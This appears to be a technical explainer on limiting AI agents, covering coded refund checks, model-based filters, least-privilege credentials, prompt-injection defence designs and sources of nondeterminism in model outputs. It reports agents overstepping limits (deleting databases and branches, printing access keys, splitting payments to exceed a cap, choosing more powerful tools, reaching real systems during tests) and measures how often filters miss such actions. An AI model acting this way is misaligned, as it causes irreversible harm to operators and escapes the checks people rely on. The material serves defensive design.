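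Limits in code can block legitimate work. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, one check was right in all 161 of its refusals, but another was right in only 5% of its refusals, so a company that installed the second would mostly be stopping actions it should allow. Even a correct limit blocks some legitimate actions. The retailer's $100 cap stops a valid refund for a broken $400 coffee machine, and someone has to deal with the waiting customer.

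People also configure such controls wrongly. Dhuri meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in his script left it on whenever he tested the rules file or no file, and he didn't notice for almost three weeks. His set-up also left the access keys of four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if a check crashed, which avoids needless refusals but means that a bug in the check removes the protection. In Lee and colleagues' deployment task, the agent had enough access to disable the approval check, so the check worked only as long as the agent left it on.

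Limits enforced in code are more dependable than instructions to the model, although the risk of misconfiguration is a serious reason not to rely on any one limit. The retailer can send a $440 test refund to its gateway and see whether the gateway blocks it. If it does, the same code will block the next $440 refund too. A model that declines the test refund, however, may still approve the next one.

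### What fixed rules cannot judge

Every violation in Shang and colleagues' test set used a tool that the agent had permission to use, so a list of allowed tools would have caught none of them. Code can check many finer conditions, such as amounts, dates and ownership of a record, if someone has written them down and the data is available. But suppose a fraudster has a customer's order number and email password, and requests a $40 refund for the customer's kettle, claiming it was cracked. The order exists, the amount is right, and the refund is within the limit, so the request passes. A rule that refunds go only to the original payment card would stop this fraud, but no rule of that kind can establish whether the kettle was cracked.

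*EAIR* (2026) shows how a correct limit on each action can fail to limit the total. In its simulation of company payments, agents could approve payments of up to $20 on their own, and a separate cap allowed $40 per quarter. Although the agents had access to the cap, spending exceeded it in 48 of 60 episodes across ten models, and in 47 of those 48 it did so through individually permitted payments. The retailer's agent could likewise pay out $440 in five refunds of $88 unless the check includes earlier refunds on the same order.

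*NOMOS* (2026) describes a fix for checks that rely on values supplied by the model. It turns written policies into checks that accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a prompt injection leads the agent to assert that a supervisor has approved a payment, the check ignores the assertion. The check cannot detect when a user lies, however.

### Filters that use a second model

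Judging whether an action fits what the user wanted requires something closer to reading comprehension, so some companies use a second model to review tool calls. Anthropic built one for Claude Code's automatic mode. In March 2026, the company reported that its incident log included an agent that deleted code branches after misinterpreting an instruction and one that attempted to change the structure of a production database. Users often want branches deleted, so a fixed ban would get in their way. By August, the reviewing model had replaced permission prompts as the default on most of the company's subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

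These filters fall between advisory and structural controls, because the agent cannot skip the review but the verdict can be wrong. In Anthropic's own measurements, relayed by gu-log (2026), the full filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the oversteps but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

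If a filter missed 17% of the retailer's ten daily breaches, 1.7 a day would remain. This assumes the filter's errors are independent of the agent's, which may not be true, since a confusing order record can cause errors in both models.

Shang and colleagues compared several filters on the tool calls of an agent that had no policy in its prompt. The best filter, a small model they had trained for the job, let forbidden calls through in about 8% of the episodes designed to produce them, compared with 13% to 15% when the policy was in Claude Sonnet 5's prompt instead. A complete check in code would let none through. The filter also blocked something in 6% to 7% of harmless episodes, while Phi-4, which had not been trained for the job, interrupted around 30%. Shang and colleagues recommend their filter for policies that nobody has turned into code, and accept that complete coded checks can be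 used directly where they exist. Anthropic offers Claude Code users a similar choice between commands that always run at fixed points and model-based checks for decisions that need judgement.

### The hierarchy of controls

Long before AI, safety engineers faced a similar choice between designing machines that cannot crush a hand and warning workers with signs. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, ranks five kinds of measure by general effectiveness. The table's definitions follow *Hazard Prevention and Control*, from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The third column applies them to the refund agent.

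| Level, most effective first | In a workplace | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | No refund tool; the agent drafts a request and a clerk pays it |
| Substitution | Replace the hazard | A tool that refunds one order, in place of general database access |
| Engineering controls | Isolate people from the hazard | A refund cap in code; a credential that cannot delete accounts |
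| Administrative controls | Change the way people work | Rules in the system prompt; guidance and training for staff |
| Personal protective equipment | Protect the worker with equipment | Backups and soft deletes, which reduce the harm from a wrong action |

Model-based filters belong between the third and fourth levels. In response to the earlier incidents, Replit introduced separate databases, which are an engineering control, and Amazon updated its guidance, which is an administrative control.

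The ranking fits AI agents less well at its lowest level. A hard hat protects only a worker who wears it, but a hosting company can delay every deletion by 48 hours without anyone having to remember to do so. This makes the delay more dependable than any instruction in a system prompt, even though it ranks one level lower. However, the delay does nothing about a refund that has already reached a fraudster's bank account.

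Controls at higher levels usually make the agent less useful. A retailer that removes the refund tool prevents the agent from issuing wrong refunds but also loses much of the reason for having it. OSHA accordingly tells employers to choose controls that are feasible as well as effective and permanent. According to an archived NIOSH page, *HIERARCHY OF CONTROLS*, elimination and substitution can be inexpensive while a process is still being designed but may require major changes once it is running. For an agent, they are easiest to apply when a developer is deciding which tools and credentials to connect.

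## Restricting the tools, credentials and data an agent can use

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five decisions involved in applying least privilege to an agent: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool the model has chosen, which arguments are acceptable, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Software applies these limits at different points between the model's output and its effect, so a later one may still stop a bad call that gets past an earlier one.

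### The path of one tool call

Suppose the model has again mistaken the order total for the price of the kettle and outputs `issue_refund(order="A-1001", amount=440)`.

Before the model produced this text, the harness had given it descriptions of only two tools, an order lookup and a refund function. The harness has no code to run if the model calls any other tool. This restriction helps only if the tools are narrow, because a single tool that accepts any database query could read or change almost everything the retailer stores.

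A short tool list also gives an agent fewer chances to use a more powerful tool than it needs. In tests of eleven models, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that most sometimes picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time, but such choices became much more common after a weaker tool had failed. A refund agent with access to an administrator's query tool might therefore use it when an order lookup times out.

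The harness next validates the arguments by checking that the order number has the right format and that the amount is a positive number. This would reject "forty dollars" but not 440. The policy check then compares the call with the retailer's rules and records, and rejects it because the amount exceeds a $100 cap.

If nobody had written that rule, the harness would attach a credential and forward the request. The payment system would still reject the request if the credential allowed only refunds of up to $100.

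Network and file isolation limits which machines and files the agent's programs can reach. The retailer might run these programs in a container, a walled-off environment on a server, that can connect only to the order and payment systems. This adds little for an agent with two narrow tools but far more for a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands, because those commands can contact other systems without passing through the policy check. A command of this kind caused the PocketOS deletion. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that a harness alone does not provide isolation.

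Finally, the payment system applies its own permissions. It might refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but that rule would allow this call because she paid $440. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. All payments from the retailer's money go through the payment system, so a $100 cap there would also apply to a second agent or a forgotten script.

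The data a tool returns also needs limits because, as OpenAI points out, a company cannot always undo a disclosure. The payment system may return a full payment record when the model needs only the confirmation number. If the harness removes the rest, the model cannot copy it into a message to the wrong customer.

### Why agents end up with too much access

Excess access was normal before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which the people and programs with cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a code-hosting service, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Such permissions go unnoticed and persist because their holders rarely use them, but an agent is more likely to do so.

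Agents often have the same permissions as the person whose account they use. A coding agent that runs under a developer's login can usually open, change and delete whatever the developer can. If the retailer's support manager connects the refund agent through her own account, the agent can also use her permissions to edit customer records and approve exceptions.

Broad tokens are also the easiest to create, as was the case at PocketOS. Developers are more tempted to use them for agents because they may not know in advance which systems a task will involve. A token that is too narrow causes an error on the first day and somebody widens it, but excess access causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

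An agent searching a project for the cause of an error may also open configuration files where developers keep access keys for their scripts. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's system treated the PocketOS agent's request like one from an automated deployment script. The token was valid, and Railway had no way to tell that its owner had created it for something else.

### Narrower credentials and separate systems

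A company can issue credentials for one task at a time, and OpenAI describes a two-stage way to do this. When a customer opens a complaint, the retailer's software creates a task token that records which agent is running, on whose behalf, and for what purpose. The harness exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. For the kettle, the credential might allow refunds of up to $100 on order A-1001 and expire after ten minutes. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it should pass on a credential no broader than its own.

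Credentials that expire are useful because stopping an agent does not cancel its access. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way. Staff responding to an incident therefore have to stop the agent and revoke its tokens, and they have fewer valid tokens to find if each one expires after ten minutes.

Agents also need their own identities, separate from employees' identities. The support manager can then keep her broad rights while the agent has few, and the retailer can suspend the agent without locking her out. Logs can also show that the agent issued a refund for a particular customer, whereas with a shared account they would show only the manager's name. The agent's rights should also depend on whom it is serving. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner,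 Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a booking assistant have the same calendar access as the user it acts for, so that a malicious user gains nothing by manipulating it.

A company can keep secrets away from the model by storing keys in a credential broker, a trusted service. The model outputs a refund call without a key, and the broker adds the key after the policy check. This prevents key theft because the model cannot reveal or reuse a key that was never in its input. The model can still misuse permitted actions, since the broker will also add the key to a mistaken refund that passes the policy check.

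Railway offers a similar connection for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that are not stored on the user's disk. This arrangement would have left no long-lived token in a file for the PocketOS agent to find. An agent can still misuse any tool that changes something, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

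Separating test systems from production, as Replit now does, limits the damage from experiments. But the credentials must be separate too, or an agent in staging can still reach production, as PocketOS's agent did. The retailer could give the agent under test a database of fake orders and a payment account that moves no money, and keep every production key off the test machines. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, so other team members can deploy code to it but cannot read its settings or logs.

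### A refund policy in pseudocode

The retailer wants the agent to refund only the customer it is talking to, only up to $100, and only once per order. A policy check for these rules might look like this:

```
function check_refund(call, session):
    order = order_database.find(call.order_id)

    if order is missing or order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
        refuse("This customer has no such order.")

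    if call.amount <= 0 or call.amount > 100:
        refuse("The amount must be above $0 and at most $100.")

    if not refund_log.claim(order.id):
        refuse("This order already has a refund.")

    allow
```

The customer's identity comes from her login and the order's owner comes from the database, so nothing in the conversation can change either. A missing order and another customer's order produce the same message, so people can't find out which order numbers exist by guessing. The `claim` function marks the order as refunded and succeeds only the first time. It looks up and marks the order in one indivisible step, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both pass before either refund appeared in the log. If the payment then definitely fails, the harness has to release the claim, or the customer will never get her refund.

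The customer with the cracked $40 kettle has logged in, and her order, A-1001, has not been refunded. Three calls show what the check can do.

**Allowed:** `issue_refund(order="A-1001", amount=40)`. The order is hers, $40 is within the limit, and the claim succeeds. The harness sends the refund.

The check refuses `issue_refund(order="A-1001", amount=440)` because the amount exceeds $100, even though the order is the customer's. It does so before claiming the order. The harness returns the reason to the model, which may then output a call for $40 or pass the case to a supervisor. The agent doesn't always recover, however. In one task in the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, it repeatedly met the refusal, found no permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts.

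The call `issue_refund(order="A-2002", amount=60)` is allowed but wrong. Another customer has bought a $40 kettle and a $60 toaster, and her kettle is cracked. The model refunds the toaster's price instead of the kettle's. The call is allowed because the order is hers, $60 is within the limit, and there is no earlier refund, so the retailer overpays by $20.

The retailer could require each call to name an item, and could cap the refund at that item's price. The check would then refuse $60 for the kettle. But if the model named the toaster by mistake, the call would pass, because the toaster costs $60. The order database holds both prices but no record of which item arrived broken.

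The once-per-order rule prevents a string of small refunds, but it also blocks a refund for the second customer if her toaster really does break the following week, so a person must handle her case.

Fixed rules work well against false claims about facts the company has on record. In another of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the simulated customer gave false information to try to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. The agents handled all 16 runs correctly with the checks in place, compared with at most one in 16 without them. Fixed rules are also consistent. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) treats an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts as a security weakness, even without an attacker.

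### When outside text redirects an agent's permissions

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in an email, web page or customer message to make an agent misuse its permissions. The system that receives the agent's request may not flag it, because the credential is valid and the agent is allowed to use the tool. Narrow permissions limit the harm, but the agent can still misuse the access it has.

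Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the assumption that models will stay vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns, which give up some flexibility in different ways:

- **Action selector:** The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results.
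- **Plan, then execute:** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. The data can affect what goes into a call but cannot add one.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, which the system then combines with the other answers.
- **Dual LLM:** One model has tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its answers along as sealed variables.
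- **Code, then execute:** The model writes a complete program for the task, and the program handles the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation:** The system deletes the user's message once it has produced a structured request, so the message cannot influence later steps.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and program-writing ideas. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a privileged model writes the trusted sequence of actions as a Python program, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks the agent to record the credit that a supplier has offered by email. The program might be:

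```
email  = read_latest_email(supplier="S-12")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the credit offered.", email)
record_credit(supplier="S-12", amount=amount)
```

The email can make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, but it cannot add a fourth line or change the supplier. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. The retailer could therefore hold any credit above $1,000 if the amount came from an email.

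This protection suits the refund agent less well, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and a dishonest customer's request would shape the program itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a very similar case, a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest matching each message against a list of permitted requests, then removing the message before the model writes its reply. They also restrict each session to the logged-in customer's data, as the pseudocode above does, so a customer who manipulates the agent can affect only their own orders.

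Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

The refund agent has all three. The retailer could remove the third by having a supervisor approve every refund. It could also remove most of the untrusted input by replacing the free-text message with a form where customers pick an order, an item and a reason from menus. Or it could keep the agent as it is and argue that the policy check counts as reliable validation. That argument is reasonable for the customer's identity and the size of the payment, but not for whether the kettle is cracked.

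Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. This is a large gap, because no attacker was involved when agents deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS, and either deletion could have happened even if the agent had read only trusted text.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The results include how often the planted instructions succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

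*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy check that blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent gathers information. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. Only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

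Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the tasks completed. For this result, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. The tests assumed an honest user, so the retailer could not let a model derive its refund limits from what a customer writes. The retailer could instead set those limits as fixed rules, which Progent does not let the drafted rules override.

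In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger downside to a different kind of rule. Their software, FORGE, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allow it if it depends on neither. They compared such rules with information-flow control, an older method that labels data and restricts where it may go.

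| Defence on AgentDojo | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only (repeating the user's request) | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Prompting and FORGE's rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Information-flow control | About the same as FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks under FORGE's rules than it would have otherwise, and about 60% fewer under information-flow control. Part of the drop under FORGE probably occurs because it treats each model output as dependent on everything in the model's input. An agent that has read one untrusted page may therefore lose permission to do something unrelated.

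Enforcing business rules, by contrast, helped agents complete more tasks. In simulated customer-service tests with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the agents, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. Reddy and colleagues also found that blocking a forbidden change can help an agent finish correctly. The refund rules above are of this kind, so the retailer has less reason to expect the losses in the table.

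Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues list both the loss and the need to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's design as drawbacks.

Checks in code take little time. FORGE's median decision on the customer-service desks took less than a millisecond, and the typical task ran less than 7% longer. By contrast, *NOMOS* reports that simulations took 74% longer on average with its own rebuilt version of a system in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge these systems, and recommends counting false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well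 as blocked attacks.

### Where restrictions fall short

Rules take a lot of work to write. The airline and retail desks in FORGE's tests each had hundreds of lines of written policy. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating such text into rules may leave out a clause or add one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies. In Reddy and colleagues' retail tests, a small coding mistake in one check blocked calls that the agent had already corrected.

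Calls that are each permitted can also cause harm together. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount may be within its limit, but renewing commits the company to a contract nobody asked for. A payment limit cannot prevent this, so OpenAI recommends separate approval for new commitments.

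The combination of permissions may be spread across several agents. Suppose one of the retailer's agents can correct customers' addresses and another can post refund vouchers to the address on file. If the first enters a wrong address, the second sends the voucher to a stranger, even though both acted within their permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the permissions of all a company's agents together, before the agents run, to find combinations that need an approval step or a redesign.

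Isolation works only if it is set up correctly and covers every route out. When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, calls to the agent's built-in tools do not pass through it. Connections also change after a company has reviewed them, for example when an update gives a read-only connector write access. According to Anadolu Agency, AI laboratories disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had reached real organisations' systems, in Anthropic's case during misconfigured evaluations. A retailer that relies on a container should test it by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside, and repeat the test after every change to the agent's tools or network settings.

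## Sources of variation between identical runs

If a customer's kettle failed 32 days after delivery, the refund agent may grant her a refund on one run and refuse it on the next. The policy check allows either outcome because the retailer's rules cap refund amounts but do not cover faulty goods returned late. Some of this variation comes from the way software picks each word of the output, and some from rounding in the servers' arithmetic. The rest comes from differences in the text, the data or the model version.

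### Sampling and temperature

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, a step called sampling. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

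p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the only realistic candidates for the agent's next token are "approve", with a score of 2, and "decline", with a score of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "approve" | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. With no random draw, the agent should output "approve" every time. If the right answer was "decline", setting the temperature to 0 has raised the retailer's error rate from 73% to 100%.

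A fixed seed can also make the draw repeatable. Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. An agent running at temperature 1 with a fixed seed would draw the same tokens on every run, as long as the probabilities stayed the same.

Operators cannot always set the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 return an error if a request changes it from the default. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A harness can also discard the setting. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) reports that the agent framework's code had treated a temperature of 0, the least random setting, as no value at all, so requests to Claude ran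 at a much more random default near 1.0.

### Rounding and server load

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the result:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
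```

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so it is lost in rounding. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

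A model's scores come from many long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute on parallel cores that may finish in a different order each time. Engineers often blame this for the variation, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that it is not the main cause. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results, and the routines that models normally use to generate text do not depend on which core finishes first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that some libraries use faster routines whose order varies, so the common explanation may still hold for particular set-ups.

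Thinking Machines Lab instead traces most of the variation to traffic. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums on its own, but a small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding, which may shift each token's score slightly. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but if "approve" and "decline" are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

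The answer one customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server, even though no information passes between their requests. The retailer cannot see or control this traffic. If it tests the agent at night and customers use it in the afternoon, batch sizes may differ, and the agent may decide some close cases differently.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

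The researchers then replaced the ordinary routines with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. A test of one prompt on one model is not enough to estimate how often the refund agent's runs would differ, but the comparison is good evidence about what causes the variation.

Queens is part of New York City, so the first split did no harm. A split between "approve" and "decline" would matter more, and long outputs give such splits more chances to occur. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's answers. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Agents produce long outputs too. If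 a run contained 20 near-ties, each with a 1% chance of going the unusual way, about 18% of runs would differ from the usual output.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. It is slower because the software can no longer divide up the work to suit the current batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on vLLM, a program companies use to run models on their own servers. The job took 26 seconds in ordinary mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. An improved routine reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than in ordinary mode.

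The developers of SGLang, a similar program, soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, with most results between 25% and 45%. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 distinct outputs in ordinary mode and one in deterministic mode. The developers still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

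On a shared server, determinism can reduce performance by more than the average slowdown. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower routines, including other customers' requests that don't need it. In one example, this cut the server's output by 56%. To reduce the slowdown, *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a repeatable size, so that the software divides the work in the same way each time and can keep most of its faster routines.

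vLLM and SGLang now include a deterministic mode, which operators have to switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the models on which developers have verified it, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode also works above temperature 0 if the seed stays the same. These modes help companies that run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on servers they control.

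Customers of hosted models get weaker assurances. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page marks the seed setting as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI attached a fingerprint to each response so that developers could tell when its servers' configuration had changed, which it said might happen a few times a year. It said outputs would "mostly" be identical if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which also offers the seed setting, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer could not find a seed setting in the company's newer Responses interface. A retailer that uses a hosted model should design the rest of its system to tolerate some variation.

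### Changes around the model

Deterministic inference guarantees the same output only for the same input to the same model, and in production both change. A provider may put a new version of a model behind an existing name. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and the dated name identifies one particular version, or snapshot. Anthropic promises in *Choosing a model* that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. A name without a date can also refer to a fixed model, as Anthropic's `claude-opus-5` does.

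A new model version can change an agent's behaviour even if it is better overall. Anthropic warns developers moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 that the new model by default reasons before answering, writes longer replies and delegates work to other agents more readily. It also recommends deleting old instructions that tell the model to double-check its work, because Opus 5 does so unprompted and the instructions lead to excessive checking. Some harnesses will also need new code, since one that treats the start of a response as the text for the customer will fail when the response begins with a block of reasoning.

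The provider also changes the software around the model. According to OpenAI's October 2026 changelog for its hosted agents, context compaction now runs in the background by default. Compaction shortens a long conversation so that it still fits in the model's input. The shortened version might be ready for a given step on one run but not on another, so the model could receive different text. An optional setting regularly reminds the model of the current time, and when it is on, two runs at different times cannot have identical inputs.

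Other changes come from the retailer. Staff may edit the system prompt, rewrite the help page that the agent searches, or update the order record between two runs. The date can also change. If the customer writes on day 30 but the run starts after midnight, the run takes place on day 31. Even when the data is the same, its sequence in the model's input can vary. If the harness looks up the order and the returns policy at the same time and adds each result as it arrives, a slow database can change which comes first.

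A one-word difference in an agent's run can change which facts the model receives next, whereas in a chatbot's answer it may only change the style. In one run for the customer with the 32-day-old kettle, the plan begins with "check the return window". The agent looks up the delivery date, finds that the return period has expired, and refuses the refund. In another run, the plan begins with "check the fault". The agent looks up the product, finds that other customers have reported the same defect, and issues the refund under the exception for faulty goods. After the first tool call, the two runs contain different information, so they may never converge, even on a perfectly deterministic server.

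### Repeatability, robustness and correctness

An agent is repeatable if the same input always leads to the same output. It is robust if similar inputs lead to similar outputs, for example when a customer rewords a request. It is correct if the output is right. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the retailer runs its agent with deterministic inference, and a customer writes "The kettle in my order came cracked". The agent refunds the order total of $440 every time it runs on that message. If she had written "My kettle arrived with a crack", it would have refunded the correct amount, $40, every time. The agent is repeatable, but it is not robust to changes in wording.

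When two tokens are nearly tied, deterministic inference picks the same one every time for an identical input, but an extra comma may change which one it picks. Customers rarely send identical messages, so in daily use the retailer gains more from robustness to small changes in input than from repeatability. Repeatability mainly helps engineers find out what went wrong.

Variation can also be harmless. For example, a retailer's agent is not repeatable if it words its apology differently each time, but this doesn't affect the retailer as long as the refund is always $40.

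Rabanser and colleagues cite a chatbot that New York City's government set up to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different answers, all wrong. With deterministic inference, all ten would probably have got the same wrong answer, which might have made the advice look more trustworthy.

The same researchers measure robustness to wording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum score of 1. They use similar ratios for changes such as reordered data fields or different date formats. These ratios can miss changes in individual results. An agent that handles 50 of 100 original requests correctly, and only the other 50 after rewording, scores a perfect 1 even though every outcome has changed, so an operator should also compare the results request by request. Repeatability is measured separately, for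 example with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

### What each remedy gives an operator

Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model. It prevents an upgrade from suddenly changing the agent and lets the retailer test a new version before switching. Sampling and rounding still cause variation. Pinned versions are also eventually retired. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The retailer can also pin its own prompts, tool descriptions and harness code, for as long as it likes.

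Recording every input and tool result lets an engineer find which step went wrong. If the agent refunded $440 for a kettle, the record shows whether the database returned the wrong price or the model misread the right one. The engineer can also resend the recorded text to the model, perhaps a hundred times. If three of the outputs contain the $440 call, the fault is occasional, and a single repeat would probably have missed it.

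During such a replay, the harness has to return the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, which would issue real refunds. The replay can follow the original run only until the model outputs a tool call that has no recorded result. The records must also be complete. With Opus 5, Anthropic requires the harness to send back the model's reasoning blocks unmodified during a tool-use loop, and its servers reject a conversation in which some of them have been edited or partly removed.

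With deterministic inference, an engineer can reproduce a fault in one attempt, much as with a conventional program, but only if the original run was also deterministic. If a company uses this slower mode only on its test server, that server may never reproduce a wrong refund issued in production.

Moving a fixed procedure out of the model and into ordinary code removes the variation from that procedure altogether. For late returns, the retailer could use the model only to sort the customer's message into a category, such as "faulty" or "changed mind", and leave the rest to code:

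```
days = today - order.delivery_date

if days <= 30:
    accept_return(order)
else if reason == "faulty" and days <= 60:
    accept_return(order)
else:
    send_to_supervisor(order)
```

For the same category, order and date, this code gives the same answer however busy the server is. The `accept_return` function can also fix the order of the steps, so that every run arranges the return before paying the refund. To write the code, the retailer has to state what its exception for faulty goods means, in this case 60 days. The old policy left the model to interpret the exception on each run.

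The category can still vary. OpenAI offers a setting that makes the model's output match a prescribed format, which could limit it to the retailer's list of categories. This prevents answers the code cannot process, but the model may still choose the wrong category, such as "changed mind" for a broken kettle.

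## Testing and releasing a system whose behaviour varies

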